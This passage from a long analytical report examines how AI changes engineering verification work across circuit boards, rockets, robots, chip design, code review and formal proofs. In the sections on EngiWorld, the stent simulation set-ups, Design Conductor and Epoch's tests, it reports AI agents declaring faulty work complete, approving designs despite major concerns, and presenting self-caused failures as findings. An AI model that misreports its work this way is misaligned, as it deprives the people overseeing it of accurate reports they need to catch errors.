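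Daniel Rhodin of E-Sharp AB proposes a partial remedy in Electronic Design's *Can AI Really Review a Schematic?* (November 2026). He argues that generative AI can find errors that rule checkers miss, but that it becomes an engineering tool only when engineers can trace every conclusion to its evidence, including the schematic and the parts list. If each warning included the pin and the datasheet page, an engineer might dismiss a false one in a minute. Checking the 50 or so false warnings and the three real ones would then take about 80 minutes instead of nearly nine hours.

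Rhodin, Ur Rehman and Dumont's team all write about AI review as company employees, and the last two describe their own companies' tools. Independent evidence is scarce. *PCB-QA* (June 2026) introduced test questions about board designs because its researchers could find no standard text-based benchmark for schematics.

### What a machine can test

Layout suits AI better than schematic design does, largely because a machine can score a layout. Quilter's AI learned by trial and error. It placed parts and tracks, then got feedback on whether the result met electrical, thermal and manufacturing constraints. This fits Wei's argument that AI improves fastest where checking is easy.

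Schematics have no equivalent score. *PCBSchemaGen* (Zou, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is usually no test suite or correct answer to compare with, and that circuit simulators take the connections as given. AI also has fewer examples to learn from. *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test* (Pearce, 2026) lists a shortage of specialised data among the main obstacles in board design.

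Zou and colleagues avoid part of this problem by turning datasheets into rules. An AI model reads each datasheet and labels the function of every pin. Ordinary software then checks a proposed schematic against those labels, basic electrical rules and standard circuit patterns, and reports which pin is wrong so that the AI can try again. With this help, a fairly small, openly available model passed 81.3% of the tasks in one of their benchmarks. Han reports that an experienced board researcher who judged more than 500 samples blind agreed very closely with the automated checker.

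The contrast between the two steps isn't absolute. Quilter's software missed the effect of the vias, and engineers still have to measure heat and interference on a real board. But machines can take over much of the checking of schematics against datasheets, which could reduce *v* considerably. Zou and colleagues still expect a review board to sign off the designs that pass. Their checker could approve the audio recorder with 70 minutes of memory, because no datasheet specifies how long the customer wants to record.

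## Mechanical, aerospace and civil engineering: checks that need a physical test

Many mechanical faults take longer to appear than a bad connection on a circuit board. A part may crack only after a million loads, or corrode only when it is used near the sea. Computers already do much of the early checking of engines, machines and structures, but later checks need a physical object, people to set it up and sometimes weeks of testing. These fields are therefore where checking is most likely to limit what engineers gain from producing first designs quickly.

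### From a geometry check to years of service

Suppose a company that makes delivery drones needs a metal bracket to hold a camera. The table lists five ways its engineers can find the bracket's faults, from the fastest and least realistic to the slowest and most realistic.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry and rules | A wall too thin for the factory to machine | Whether the bracket is strong enough | Software |
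| Simulation | Bending in a hard landing | Anything the model leaves out, such as a flaw in the metal | An engineer sets it up and a computer runs it |
| Prototype test | Shaking at certain motor speeds | Differences between copies, slow wear | Technicians and engineers |
| Qualification test | Cracks after long vibration or in extreme cold | Uses that nobody planned for | Test staff, often with machines running unattended |
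| Service | Corrosion, customers who fit heavier cameras | Faults that nobody reports | Customers and maintenance staff |

Geometry checks take little time. In *CADEngBench*, Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera (2026) screen parts for walls thinner than 1 mm, holes narrower than 2 mm and holes more than eight times as deep as they are wide. They warn that passing these screens doesn't certify that a factory can make the part.

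How long a simulation takes depends on the part and on how detailed the model is. The usual method for calculating stress, *finite-element analysis*, divides a part into many small pieces and calculates how each one stretches and pushes on its neighbours. In Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, simulating a plate with a hole takes less than a second. Simulating a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that holds a vessel in the body open, takes about two hours, because the metal bends permanently as a balloon expands it. A more detailed model, which also covers damage inside the metal and the squeezing of the stent before insertion, takes 17 to 39 hours.

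Physical tests can take months, though the product may run for only a few minutes of that time. The Exploration Company (2026) fired its Huracan engine, which it is developing for lunar landers, 26 times in seven weeks, for a total of 375 seconds. ESA's *Hot summer for Europe's reusable rocket engine* reports that an early prototype of Europe's larger Prometheus engine first ignited in June 2023 and reached a 30-second burn that October. Later in development, engineers test the parts together, which can reveal faults in how the tanks, engine and launch pad interact that a firing on a test bench would miss. CNES's *Successful first ignition of the Vulcain 2.1 engine* describes a test in November 2023 in which engineers filled the main stage of the Ariane 6 rocket on its launch pad, ran a full countdown and fired the engine for more than seven minutes.

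Civil engineers usually don't build a full-scale prototype of a bridge to test. They rely on simulation, tests of material samples and inspection during construction, and a licensed engineer is responsible for the result. A design fault that these checks miss may therefore first appear in the finished bridge.

### What AI can now design

The best-known test of language models on this kind of work is already out of date. In *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025), models attempted 101 design tasks from nine fields, including control systems, robotics and electronics, and evaluation programs graded the results, often by simulation. The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34% of the time. In mechanical systems and structures, the highest scores were 29% and 50%, though those fields had only seven and 13 tasks.

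The models did much better when they could see their results and try again. On a subset of 71 tasks, o3 passed nearly 60% after ten rounds. The most common causes of failure in three of the models were gaps in engineering knowledge and broken constraints, while arithmetic errors caused 9% or less of failures. A simulator can catch many broken constraints without a person's help, so a low first-try score doesn't necessarily mean a lot of human checking.

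Computer-aided design (CAD) models pose another difficulty because engineers need to change them later. Singh and colleagues had eight AI models each write a program to generate each of 300 parts. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced a valid solid, and 58% of those broke at least one requirement or manufacturing rule. In one program, the number meant to set the radius of a flange also changed the base of a cone and the spacing of the bolts. At the smallest setting, the stress was three times that in the reference part. An engineer who checked only the default size could have missed the problem.

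The models were considerably better at editing an existing part, succeeding 59% to 72% of the time. That favours companies with a large library of proven designs. Each model had only one try at each task, and none is among the latest.

*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as agents that could operate professional engineering software for up to five hours. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 44.7 out of 100 across tasks that also included electronics and 3D graphics. No model scored above 12.5 on preparing parts for machining. Only six of 168 runs succeeded on tasks that required agents to pass work through several specified programs.

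Some of these failures reflect trouble with software rather than with engineering. Four of those tasks also had a version in which agents could choose their own tools and were judged only on the final design. The agents succeeded in 13 of 28 runs of that version, compared with none of 28 when they had to follow the prescribed steps.

The strongest models usually failed by declaring faulty work finished, which accounted for 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and 74% of Claude Opus 5's. One agent cut a fluid channel into the wrong face of a part and reported that it had met every requirement. Reviewers therefore can't save much time by trusting an agent's own report, and need measurements made independently of the agent.

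### A better stent, in simulation

GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than any in those tests, redesigned the magnesium stent with much less trouble. Starostina and colleagues gave it a CAD description with about 1,650 adjustable values and a budget of 15 simulations, one of which was used for the original design. The goal was to reduce the strain in the bends of the mesh without making the expanded stent narrower or using more metal. The model read the results of each simulation, wrote its own programs to analyse them and proposed the next designs. It reduced the strain score by 32% in 35 hours, with $19 in language-model fees. Tosca, an established industrial program for improving shapes, reduced the score by 10% from the same starting point and then stopped improving, though Starostina and colleagues acknowledge that an expert might have got better results with it.

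The gain was smaller in a more realistic check. An earlier design by the same model had reduced the score by 25% in the ordinary simulation. In the more detailed simulation, the reduction was 14%. The most damaged spot had 63% less damage than in the original stent, but slightly more of the metal passed the threshold at which tiny holes start to join up. The new stent also needed about 16% more force to compress it for insertion. A surgeon might well prefer it, but a single score hides such trade-offs, and Starostina and colleagues report no physical test.

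People still had to write the simulation set-up, including the loads, the limits and what the model could change. This work is partly specification and partly preparation for checking. On a simpler problem, the researchers had six language models write the set-up. Five produced a working study in most sessions, but the weakest accepted set-ups that measured the wrong thing, and it reported success. Someone who reviewed only the final number would have had no reason to suspect the error.

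### Rocket engines from a program of rules

LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, designs rocket engines with software called Noyron and has fired several of them. The company calls Noyron a "Large Computational Engineering Model", but it works differently from a large language model. According to a company release carried by Zawya, Noyron "encodes physics-informed logic" and generates hardware without human intervention. People therefore do much of the engineering before any particular engine exists, by writing and correcting the rules.

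In the first reported firing, in June 2024, a kerosene engine producing 5 kilonewtons of thrust completed a long burn at a British test site. The site's operator, AEL, confirms this in *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024). TCT Magazine reports that LEAP 71 then fired a new design every 30 days.

LEAP 71 later designed, built and tested two 20-kilonewton methane engines in less than three weeks, according to *LEAP 71 Successfully Tests Two Fully 3D Printed Methane Rocket Engines*. 3D Printing Industry reports that the engine with a conventional bell-shaped nozzle ran stably at its intended thrust. The other engine was an aerospike, in which the exhaust flows along a central spike. It reached full pressure, but start-up problems limited it to one burn. The company is using the results to improve how its engines start and shut down.

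The aerospike shows what a physical test adds. The design was apparently sound enough to reach full pressure, but starting an engine involves rapid changes that are harder to predict than steady running. Davies quotes LEAP 71 as saying Noyron now produces "first-time-right" kerosene engines and is close to doing so for methane. If that's true, earlier tests have improved the rules enough for later designs to need fewer attempts. But the company hasn't published a count of failed engines alongside the claim.

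An engine also needs much more testing after a successful first firing before it is qualified. The Exploration Company's 26 firings covered the full range of thrust and several restarts, which an engine must handle to land on the Moon and take off again. LEAP 71's next engine is ten times as powerful as the two methane ones. Aspire Space (2026), which plans to use it in a spacecraft, announced in March that a manufacturer had finished making it and that firing would follow later in the year. Designing and making such engines has become quick, but there are no published figures for how many hours people spent testing them.

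### Robots that crossed the course only in simulation

LEAP 71's tests can't show how often AI designs fail, because there are few of them and the company chooses what to publish. *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) provides a better estimate. The researchers had language models design small robots to cross obstacles such as a wall, a rope or a seesaw, using toy-brick-style parts, motors and a 3D-printed piece. Whenever a design passed in simulation, the researchers built it by hand and tried it on a real course.

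The first simulator used public data about the parts. Fifteen robots passed its test, but none crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart and gears came out of mesh.

The researchers then had an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, correct the simulator. The agent asked people to make simple measurements, one of which showed that a friction pin resisted turning less than a fifth as strongly as assumed. It also compared videos of real runs with their simulated versions and adjusted the simulator's physics until the two matched. It kept a change only if the result also held for runs it had not used for fitting.

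Of the designs that passed in the corrected simulator, 66% also worked in reality, from 77% for the easiest obstacles to 42% for the hardest. When agents saw videos of their failures on the two easier levels, they redesigned the robots and fixed most of those failures, raising the success rate on those levels from 73% to 93%. The agents were fixing failures they had already seen on the same course, so 93% isn't an estimate of how often a new design would work.

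### Do fast simulators remove the limit?

Engineers increasingly use AI to speed up simulation. A *surrogate model* is typically a neural network that has learned from many slow simulations, or from test data, to predict the result for a similar design almost instantly. Grosser describes these models as very fast but variable in accuracy, and recommends them for early screening, with conventional simulation for the final checks. Unlike a surrogate model, the corrected robot simulator still calculates the physics step by step, but it also depends on data and can be wrong about designs that differ from those it learned from.

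Grosser writes that in the car industry AI "has collapsed the need for physical validation", but he gives no figures. He is more convincing when he argues that prototypes will increasingly serve to calibrate models. The robot researchers did something similar when they built and tested 26 robots to correct the simulator, which took about 27 hours of human work. The robots they tested afterwards took about 1.8 hours each, so correcting the simulator took about as much work as testing 15 more designs. This was worthwhile, given that none of the first 15 had worked.

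A company would have to repeat at least part of this work if it changed its materials or used the product in harsher conditions. The lower success rate on the hardest obstacles suggests that a simulator can quickly become less reliable near the limits of what it has learned.

The simulator's mistakes matter more when engineers use it to search through many designs. When good designs are rare, even a low error rate can leave many bad ones among those accepted, as in the earlier arithmetic. An optimizer can make this worse because it moves toward designs that score well, including those that score well only because the simulator is wrong.

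Tosca had a related problem with the original stent. It kept lowering its stress target, eventually by 39%, while strain built up in areas that the target didn't cover. The most strained spot ended up far beyond the range for which the researchers had data on the metal, and a faster simulator would have led Tosca to the same bad design sooner.

Learned simulators can therefore replace many physical tests, but not all of them, and they add a model that somebody has to validate. As with automated tests, how much human work they save depends mainly on how many similar designs share the preparation. A car company that slightly changes the same kind of door every year could gain much more than the builders of a one-off bridge, unless the builders could reuse a model developed for earlier bridges.

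### Choosing between drones by numbers or by looks

When AI produces many acceptable designs, somebody still has to choose one. In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) tested how well people make that choice. Their participants were 156 students, 29 of them drone pilots or hobbyists and 127 from an engineering design course. The students chose from two, eight or 16 AI-generated drone designs. They saw 3D images, tables and charts of performance, or both.

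The students were most likely to choose the best design when they saw only the numbers, and adding images generally made them less accurate. With two options, almost everybody chose the better drone from the numbers alone, but more than a third of them switched to the more conventional-looking one when they could also see the images. They tended to prefer symmetrical drones with all the propellers on one level. One student said that an unusual design had the best statistics but added, "I don't think it would actually work in real life."

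That student may have had a point. The researchers judged which drone was best by its simulated hover time and lift and its cost, without flying any of them. One task, monitoring wildfires, required the drone to fly steadily in crosswinds, but the score didn't include steadiness. The students also knew they were supposed to use their engineering judgment about real conditions. Some of their switches may have come from prejudice against odd-looking drones, and others from reasonable doubts about the simulator. Given that all 15 early robots failed, it would be unwise to assume the simulator was always right.

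All the participants were students, so practising engineers might have chosen differently. The students were less accurate with eight or 16 options than with two, which suggests that a tool offering hundreds of designs could make the choice harder. But the task also changed with the number of options, which may explain some of the difference. Xu and colleagues suggest letting people judge the numbers before they see the images. If engineers then change their minds, they could run another test, such as a flight in strong wind.

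### When design falls from ten weeks to one

Suppose the drone company used to spend ten weeks designing a bracket and eight weeks testing it. With AI, the design takes one week and the tests still take eight. Testing's share of the elapsed time has risen from 44% to 89%, and an engineer could easily conclude that the job is now mostly checking.

But most of the testing time may pass without anyone working on the test. Suppose two engineers work full-time on the design. For the tests, a technician and an engineer spend the first week attaching sensors and mounting the bracket on a machine that shakes it. The machine then runs for six weeks, and a technician checks on it for five hours a week. In the last week, an engineer examines the bracket for cracks and writes a report.

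| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total elapsed time | 18 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Testing's share of elapsed time | 44% | 89% |
| Human hours on design | 800 | 80 |
| Human hours on testing | 150 | 150 |
| Testing's share of human hours | 16% | 65% |

Testing takes up a much larger share of human work, but the number of testing hours doesn't change, and the engineers have 720 hours free for something else. The design figure includes all of the first ten weeks, although some of that time would have gone into simulation, which is a form of checking. If AI speeds up those simulations too, total checking hours fall.

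Testing hours can rise even when elapsed time doesn't. This happens if the new designs fail more often. If the chance of passing drops from 80% to 50% and every failure means starting again, each accepted bracket needs 300 hours of testing on average instead of about 188, but the company still finishes sooner, in an average of 18 weeks instead of 22.5. Testing hours also rise if the company uses its free time to test three brackets at once. With enough machines, the tests would still take eight weeks, but they could require up to 450 hours of work.

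How much of a test is spent waiting depends on the product. Builders commonly test concrete by crushing samples 28 days after pouring. The concrete hardens by itself, and crushing a sample takes minutes. The Huracan rocket engine ran for just over six minutes in a seven-week campaign, so its engineers can't have spent much of that time watching it run. They may have been preparing the engine, inspecting it and studying the data, or waiting for parts and good weather. The Exploration Company doesn't say how many people worked on the tests or for how long.

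Guo, Singh and Gao's teams tested AI models but did not time engineers, and LEAP 71 has reported time in weeks rather than working hours. None of this work compares the hours that mechanical, aerospace or civil engineers spent on checking before and after they adopted AI, so it doesn't show whether those hours have risen.

The robots come closest to providing a figure, although researchers built them and the hours are estimates based on timing one robot. Building and testing the 87 robots in the main test took about 156 hours, or nearly three hours for each one that worked. Assembly took about 112 of those hours, and repairs, resetting the course and filming took about 44. Many companies would record the assembly as prototyping, but the researchers did it only to find out whether the designs worked.

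The AI agents' designs made this work take longer than necessary. Their typical successful design had 114 pieces, 2.6 times as many as the simplest successful design for the same task. At 43 seconds a piece, a person needed about 80 minutes to build it, compared with about 30 for the simplest design. Robots with fewer pieces were also more likely to work on the real course. Nobody had asked the agents to make the robots easy to build, and extra pieces carried no penalty in the simulator.

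## Checks done by machines

Somebody had to snap those robots together by hand, but most checks on a program or a chip run on a computer. AI that can produce a design can perhaps check it too, which would leave engineers with little checking to do. This is the most serious objection to the idea that AI turns designers into checkers.

Machines already do some of the checking. The software company with the doubling target sends most of its pull requests to an AI reviewer, and chip engineers in the 2026 Siemens survey use AI mainly for checking tasks. The human hours saved depend on what people must supply before a machine can check anything and how much work its results create.

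### From 219 words to a processor

Design Conductor, an AI agent from the company Verkor, designs and checks chips. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that the agent took a 219-word requirements document for a small processor and produced several complete layouts in 12 hours with no further human input.

The document specified a processor that runs RISC-V, an openly published set of basic instructions. The processor had to average no more than 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, and the agent was to aim for a speed of 1.6 gigahertz and the highest possible score on CoreMark, a standard speed test. The agent also had to compare its processor with Spike, an existing RISC-V simulator that served as the reference model.

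The agent first wrote a proposal describing what each part of the processor would do, and then reviewed it. For the multiplier, a second agent traced seven situations, such as two multiplications in a row, one clock tick at a time. It approved the design "with minor concerns", although its list included two major ones. The first agent then wrote the code and a small testbench for each module, and fixed each module until it passed.

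It then ran whole programs on the assembled design and compared the results with Spike's, including the contents of the processor's *registers*, the small slots that hold the numbers it is working on. One of these comparisons exposed a fault in how the design handled jumps. The processor works like an assembly line, with up to five instructions in progress at once, so when a program jumps elsewhere, the processor has already fetched the instruction after the jump and must discard it. The agent's design did not, so that instruction ran and put a number in register 5 when the next write should have gone to register 2.

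The agent converted the simulation's record of 403 signals into a table and wrote a short program to search it. It found that the processor recognised the jump correctly but didn't clear the instructions behind it. It then corrected the code and tested again.

The original proposal specified that a jump should clear those instructions. The agent introduced the mistake when it turned the proposal into code, so even a perfect review of the proposal would not have found it. The module tests did not detect it either, probably because it involved several stages working together. The comparison revealed it because Spike's output didn't depend on anything the agent had written.

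Once the test programs matched, the agent worked on timing. It read timing reports from the layout tools, rewrote slow parts and took several variants to layout to see which was fastest. The best reached 1.48 gigahertz, 7.5% below the target, with a CoreMark score similar to that of an Intel Celeron from 2011.

No factory could make Krishna and colleagues' "tape-out ready" result as it stands, because its layout follows ASAP7, a set of design rules that imitates a 7-nanometre manufacturing process for academic research. Hsu used the same rules in *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7* and warns that such results are not targets for manufacture. Somebody would have to redo the layout for a real process before a manufactured chip could reveal faults that simulation had missed.

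### What people supplied

Engineers had already written Spike, the RISC-V manuals and the layout tools. Spike mattered most, because without it the agent would have needed another way to find out what each program should do.

Hsu, an independent researcher, repeated much of the exercise with publicly available Claude models on a single workstation. Four runs took two and a half hours in total and cost $9.80 in AI usage. The only human contribution to each design was a specification of 50 to 100 lines. The agent checked a simple processor against Spike, then used that processor as the reference for faster ones. If the simple processor had contained a mistake, the faster ones could have had the same mistake and still matched it.

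Hsu's checks were also narrower than Verkor's. They compared the order in which instructions ran, so they would catch a wrong number only if it changed which instruction came next. Still, because of these checks, failed attempts took little human time. In ten earlier runs, Hsu's agents introduced an average of 2.8 faults per run in the processor code, yet every run ended with a layout that broke no manufacturing rules.

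Although the specification was short, Krishna and colleagues found that they had to word it very precisely and make its targets measurable. When they left out the limit on clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a processor that was much slower at handling jumps. When they included it, the agent added a counter to its testbench and measured whether it was meeting the limit. The 12 hours don't include the time it took to discover that the specification needed this limit.

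They also think experienced architects will remain essential. The agent sometimes reasoned about hardware code as if it were software that runs line by line, and once concluded that fewer lines of code would make the circuit faster. When its design missed a timing target, it tried to rebuild the pipeline before looking for a simpler explanation. The agent eventually corrected such mistakes using the timing reports, but an experienced architect might have avoided them.

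Krishna and colleagues expect verification work to move to the start of a project, with people preparing a test of the whole chip before the agent starts designing. They predict that teams will take even the most complex chips to tape-out in three to six months, down from 18 to 36. A small processor whose correct behaviour was already public is weak evidence for that prediction, and Verkor has a product to promote. They report that the agent also fixed faults in a larger processor, but they give no figures.

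If they are right about the order of work, people would specify more before the design and check less after it, as Narayanan and Kapoor's view suggests. The smoke-alarm company has no equivalent of Spike for its rule about three high readings, so it would have to write one.

### When the checker makes the designer's mistake

Suppose an AI agent writes both the smoke-alarm circuit and its tests. The specification requires three high readings in a row but doesn't cover what happens if someone presses the hush button after the second. The agent assumes that the count continues and writes both the circuit and the test on that assumption, so the test always passes. A different engineer writing the test might have assumed that the count starts again, and the disagreement would have revealed the gap in the specification.

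A checker that shares the designer's blind spots can let through many more flawed designs than one that doesn't. As an invented example, suppose 100 out of every 1,000 designs contain a flaw. A checker whose mistakes are unrelated to the designer's misses 10% of the flawed designs, so 10 get through, or 1% of all designs. A checker with the same blind spots as the designer misses 60%, so 60 get through, or 6% of all designs.

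Running the second checker again wouldn't help much. Suppose that, out of 100 flawed designs, it can never detect the flaws in 50, because they come from misunderstandings it shares with the designer, and it misses a fifth of the others at random. The first run lets through 50 + 10 = 60 flawed designs. A second run reduces that to 52, and further runs can't bring it below 50. If the independent checker's misses are random, a second run reduces its total from 10 to 1. With either checker, the team sees the same two clean reports for any design that passes both runs.

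Published evidence suggests that AI checkers miss many faults. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty program specifications written by AI. That falls between the two invented rates. But the missed faults may have been hard to spot, so the figure doesn't show how many misses came from shared blind spots.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run an experiment on other AI models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures, which its own setting had caused, as a major finding about the models' abilities.

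Epoch later tested six models, including newer versions of the leading ones. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard for employees. People therefore still have to check such work, but neither result measures how often a model misses its own mistakes.

A more direct test would be to give the same flawed designs to a copy of the designer's model, an unrelated model and an engineer, and record which flaws each one missed. If the copy missed the same flaws as the designer and the others caught them, the team would know it needed a different checker, not just more checks. Design Conductor wrote most of its own tests but found the jump fault because Spike supplied an independent answer.

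### AI reviewers and growing queues

A machine can also check well and still leave people with more work. In February 2025 GitHub released a preview of Copilot Reviewer, an AI tool that comments on pull requests, though a human maintainer still decides whether to merge them. Xu, Medappa and Tunc, who had helped study Copilot's 2021 preview, examined the reviewer's effects in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). They compared 689 maintainers who started using it with 1,902 who didn't, across 3,937 active projects written mainly in Python.

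After adopting it, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests a month, with about 14% more review comments on each. Pull requests from people jumped in the first month, then fell below the comparison group's level, while those from automated accounts kept rising. Most of these accounts were simple rule-based programs, not AI agents, so AI coding tools probably don't explain much of that rise.

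People's contributions also became smaller, with 14% fewer added lines and 34% fewer changed files. At any given moment, an open request from a person was about 4% more likely to be merged if the AI had reviewed it, while one from an automated account was about 21% less likely.

Xu and colleagues conclude that AI review makes reviewing more efficient but adds to maintainers' burden. However, they counted requests and comments, not the hours maintainers spent on them. If the AI reviewer cut the time per request by a tenth, maintainers could handle 10% more requests in about the same time. The extra comments may also include the AI's own. Maintainers also chose when to start using the tool, so some may have adopted it because they expected a busy period. The study is fairly good evidence that AI review doesn't eliminate the queue of requests, but weaker evidence that it lengthens it.

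The search for security flaws shows the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used one of them to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. When Anthropic reported its early results, people, mostly from outside security firms, had carefully assessed 1,752 of the serious ones and found that about 91% were real.

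That is a good success rate, but somebody still has to confirm and repair each flaw. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 flaws to projects' maintainers and knew of repairs for 629, or about one in eight. Some reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without telling the company. Still, Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) says the bottleneck has moved to "verification, triage, and patching". These flaws were in the code before AI found them, which means much of the repair work was already needed but had gone unnoticed.

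Less accurate tools create work with little benefit. Xu and colleagues cite the widely used data-transfer project cURL, which stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January 2026 after poor AI-generated reports took up too much of its maintainers' time. If each report takes an hour to assess, maintainers spend 1.1 hours per real flaw with a tool that is right 91% of the time, and 20 hours with one that is right 5% of the time.

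### Proofs that nobody has to read

Mathematical proof avoids part of the problem of shared mistakes. In a proof language such as Lean or Rocq, a small program called a *kernel* checks every step and rejects any that doesn't follow from the ones before, even if the author believes it does. An AI model can therefore try any number of proofs, and if the kernel is sound, people don't have to trust the model or read its proofs.

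Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. Tolmach and Klaus mention a few exceptions, including seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. Experts worked on it for years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

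The project started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed huge numbers of generated inputs to a program to see whether it crashes. Google runs such tests on many open-source libraries. Even billions of inputs can miss the one that causes a crash, while a proof covers every input within its limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 places where the tests feed data into a library. They show that for inputs under 64 megabytes, the program will finish normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

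Reading the proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) at 1,000 lines an hour would take one person about 90 years of full-time work. Nobody has to read them, because the kernel checks them.

Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, built an AI system that wrote its proofs in 11.4 hours for $467. It started from descriptions of what each public function should do and a library of facts it could assume. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) puts the average cost of verification at a few dollars per line of code. At that price, proving a 1,000-line component would cost about as much as a week's work by the $250,000-a-year engineer in the chip example.

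### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows that a statement follows from certain assumptions, but not that the statement is the one that matters. A discount library that turned a $50 order into a $500 one could still satisfy the property Claude proved, which is that the library doesn't crash.

The project could cover so many libraries partly because "the program must not crash" means roughly the same thing for all of them, so nobody had to write down what each library was for. Proving that a library does its own job correctly requires a separate specification.

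*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved several security properties of the messaging system Signal directly for the compiled program, such as that stealing today's keys doesn't expose yesterday's messages. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and rules describing the processor. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications. If a reviewer can check 100 lines an hour, reading the trusted lines once would take 260 hours, or about six and a half weeks of work. That is far less than reading the proofs would take, but the reviewer must understand both cryptography and the proof language.

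The assumptions can also be wrong. Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries describe programs running on a simplified model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most servers and laptops use other kinds of processor, which need different compiled versions of the libraries, so the proofs don't automatically apply to them. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people still have to validate the models of the processor and of Linux. He prefers "formally verifying X properties of Y" to calling software "formally verified", because the speaker then has to say what the proof covers.

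When AI writes the specification too, it may prove the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus give a small example from a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into a proof language. The test included a deliberately false claim, that if 3^*x* = 5 then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). One system translated the claim correctly except that it required *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

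The same thing can happen with real software. In another test, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of part of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude essentially returned a description from the original research paper on the method Etcd uses. It passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored almost 100% for correct grammar but only about 46% for matching the program.

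Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which does this kind of work for clients, so they have an interest in showing that specifications need experts. But their examples come from other researchers' tests. They also suggest ways for machines to check a formal description, such as running it and the real program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results, much as Design Conductor did with Spike. The comparison can catch a description that doesn't match the program, but if the program itself does the wrong thing, a description that matches it will still pass.

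Keles adds that correctness is easier to define in some parts of a program than in others. He compares a database to a car's engine, whose requirements engineers can state precisely, and a user interface to the car's seat, whose comfort they can't judge with a formula.

### When machine checks replace people

Machine checks can replace most human checking when something outside the AI already determines the right answer and can be reused across many designs. Otherwise, people have to supply the answer themselves, which shifts their work toward writing specifications.

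| Design | What determines the right answer | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Library that must not crash | One rule that suits every program | Review the rule and the model of the computer |
| RISC-V processor | Spike | Set targets and guide the architecture |
| Secure messaging | Trusted specifications | Guide and review the specifications |
| Smoke-alarm chip | Nothing until somebody writes a reference model | Write the model and settle what the hush button does |
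| Audio recorder with 70 minutes of memory | The customer, who hasn't said | Ask the customer |

The answer also has to be quick and easy to get. Spike can run another program in seconds, but somebody has to mount a bracket to find out whether it cracks after a million loads, unless the team trusts its simulator to predict that.

People may also stop checking AI's work on a task once it has a long enough record of getting it right. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff have now partly automated that step. A bad chart is easy to spot and replace, but the same success rate would be far too low for a chip, where each failure could cost millions.

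As with automated tests, preparation time counts too. Suppose the smoke-alarm company spends 100 hours checking each chip. With a reference model, it needs 10 hours per chip, but writing and reviewing the model takes 120. Checking ten chips that follow the same rules then takes 220 hours, including the work on the model, instead of 1,000.

If each later chip behaves differently, and the team has to spend 80 hours revising the model and 10 hours checking, each chip takes 90 hours instead of 100. Recorded checking time would fall by 90%, but the engineers would work almost as long as before, mostly on specification.

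AI could also draft the revised model and save many of those 80 hours. But an agent that misreads the hush rule when designing the circuit may misread it the same way in the reference model, and comparing the two would then not reveal the error. Somebody who knows what the company intended still has to read the model, or at least decide what should happen when a person presses the button after the second high reading.

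## Who can check: experience, training and legal responsibility

Whoever reads that reference model has to know enough to notice a mistake in it. For a bridge, the law may also require that person to hold a licence. AI could make it much easier for a beginner to produce a design but no easier to judge one. Companies would still depend on experienced checkers, who learned much of what they know by doing the work that AI now does.

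### Beginners and a robot dog

Several experiments have found that AI helps less experienced programmers most. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes two of them. In one, programmers with GitHub's Copilot finished a task 55.5% faster than those without it, and in the other, AI raised output at large companies by about 27%. Beginners gained more than experts in both. There are exceptions. When Kenyan small-business owners got advice from AI, those already doing well improved their results and those struggling did worse. At the software company with the doubling target, managers gained more than any group of engineers.

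Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a small hardware experiment from August 2025. Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers, none with much experience of robots, into two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. Each team spent a day trying to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. They started with the manufacturer's controller, then wrote their own control program, and finally tried to make the robot find and retrieve the ball by itself.

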